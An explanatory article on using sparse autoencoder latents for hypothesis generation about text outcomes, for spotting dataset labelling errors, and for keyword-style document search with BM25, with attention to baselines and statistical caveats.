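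Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. If a latent suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, a researcher can have people or a language model mark which headlines mention protest, then check whether those headlines get more clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter if the latent was inactive on some of those headlines. The test catches false leads, but it can't recover a concept that has no latent, because that concept never becomes a candidate. The differences between training runs suggest that any single dictionary has many such gaps.

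### Generating hypotheses about headlines

The main test of this argument outside language models is a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues summarise. It starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines with their level of engagement or speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. The method has three steps:

1. Turn each text into a vector with an embedding model, and train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors.
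2. Select the latents whose activations best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model label these latents, and turn each label into a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protest receive more engagement".

The most informative baseline omits the autoencoder and selects coordinates of the embedding vectors directly. The texts, embeddings and remaining steps are the same, so this comparison isolates the contribution of the code. The study also compared the method with topic models, counts of short phrases, and asking a language model for hypotheses. The autoencoder method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

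Earlier enthusiasm for latents lacked this kind of comparison, and here the code did better than the raw vectors. This is only one study, though, and Movva is also a lead author of the paper that makes the general argument. Testing many latents also produces false positives. If 1,000 latents have no relation to clicks, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level, so researchers have to check each hypothesis on texts that weren't used to select it. Even then, they have shown only a correlation. To learn whether mentioning protest causes more clicks, they would have to vary the headlines.

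*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also gives a reason for caution about using latents for discovery. The researchers found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of a grammar dataset. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with the dataset's labels on a quarter of them. But the researchers later found that logistic regression on the activations could also identify such labelling errors.

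The same thing happened with a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent for punctuation showed that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. A classifier trained on the raw activations would have revealed this too if it had been run over millions of other tokens, because it responded most strongly to punctuation.

In both cases researchers made the discovery using latents, but they could have made it with a simpler method. The latents did have some practical advantages. Tools for labelling and browsing them already existed, and they can separate several differences between two sets of texts, whereas a classifier blends them into one direction. Unexpected concepts are hard to find when inspecting latents one at a time, so Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a map of their labelled latents, but they tested it only with a case study and no baselines.

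### Searching with latents

In search, the code can work better than a model's usual output, even though the user knows what they are looking for. Many search models combine the activation vectors of a document's tokens into one vector, then compare it with a vector for the query. *Latent Terms* instead encodes each token with a sparse autoencoder, adds up the codes, and treats each active latent as a word in the document.

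It then ranks documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search that gives rare words more weight. If n of N documents contain a word, the weight is

ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one found in 100,000 has a weight of 2.2. Raw activations would not work because nearly every coordinate is non-zero on every token. If each coordinate were treated as a word, every word would appear in every document, and the formula could not distinguish rare words from common ones.

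The autoencoders had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token. The researchers trained them on general web text, without examples of queries and relevant documents. Ranking by latents beat the model's own scoring on both single-vector search models they tested. The improvement was especially large on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of using one vector per document. The strongest single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant documents in their top 20 results on LIMIT, while keyword search finds over 95%.

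The code contains no more information than the token activations it comes from, as the data processing inequality requires. It can still outperform the model's usual scoring, because that scoring merges the tokens into one vector and discards some of the information. A fair comparison would be between the code and another method that keeps the tokens separate.
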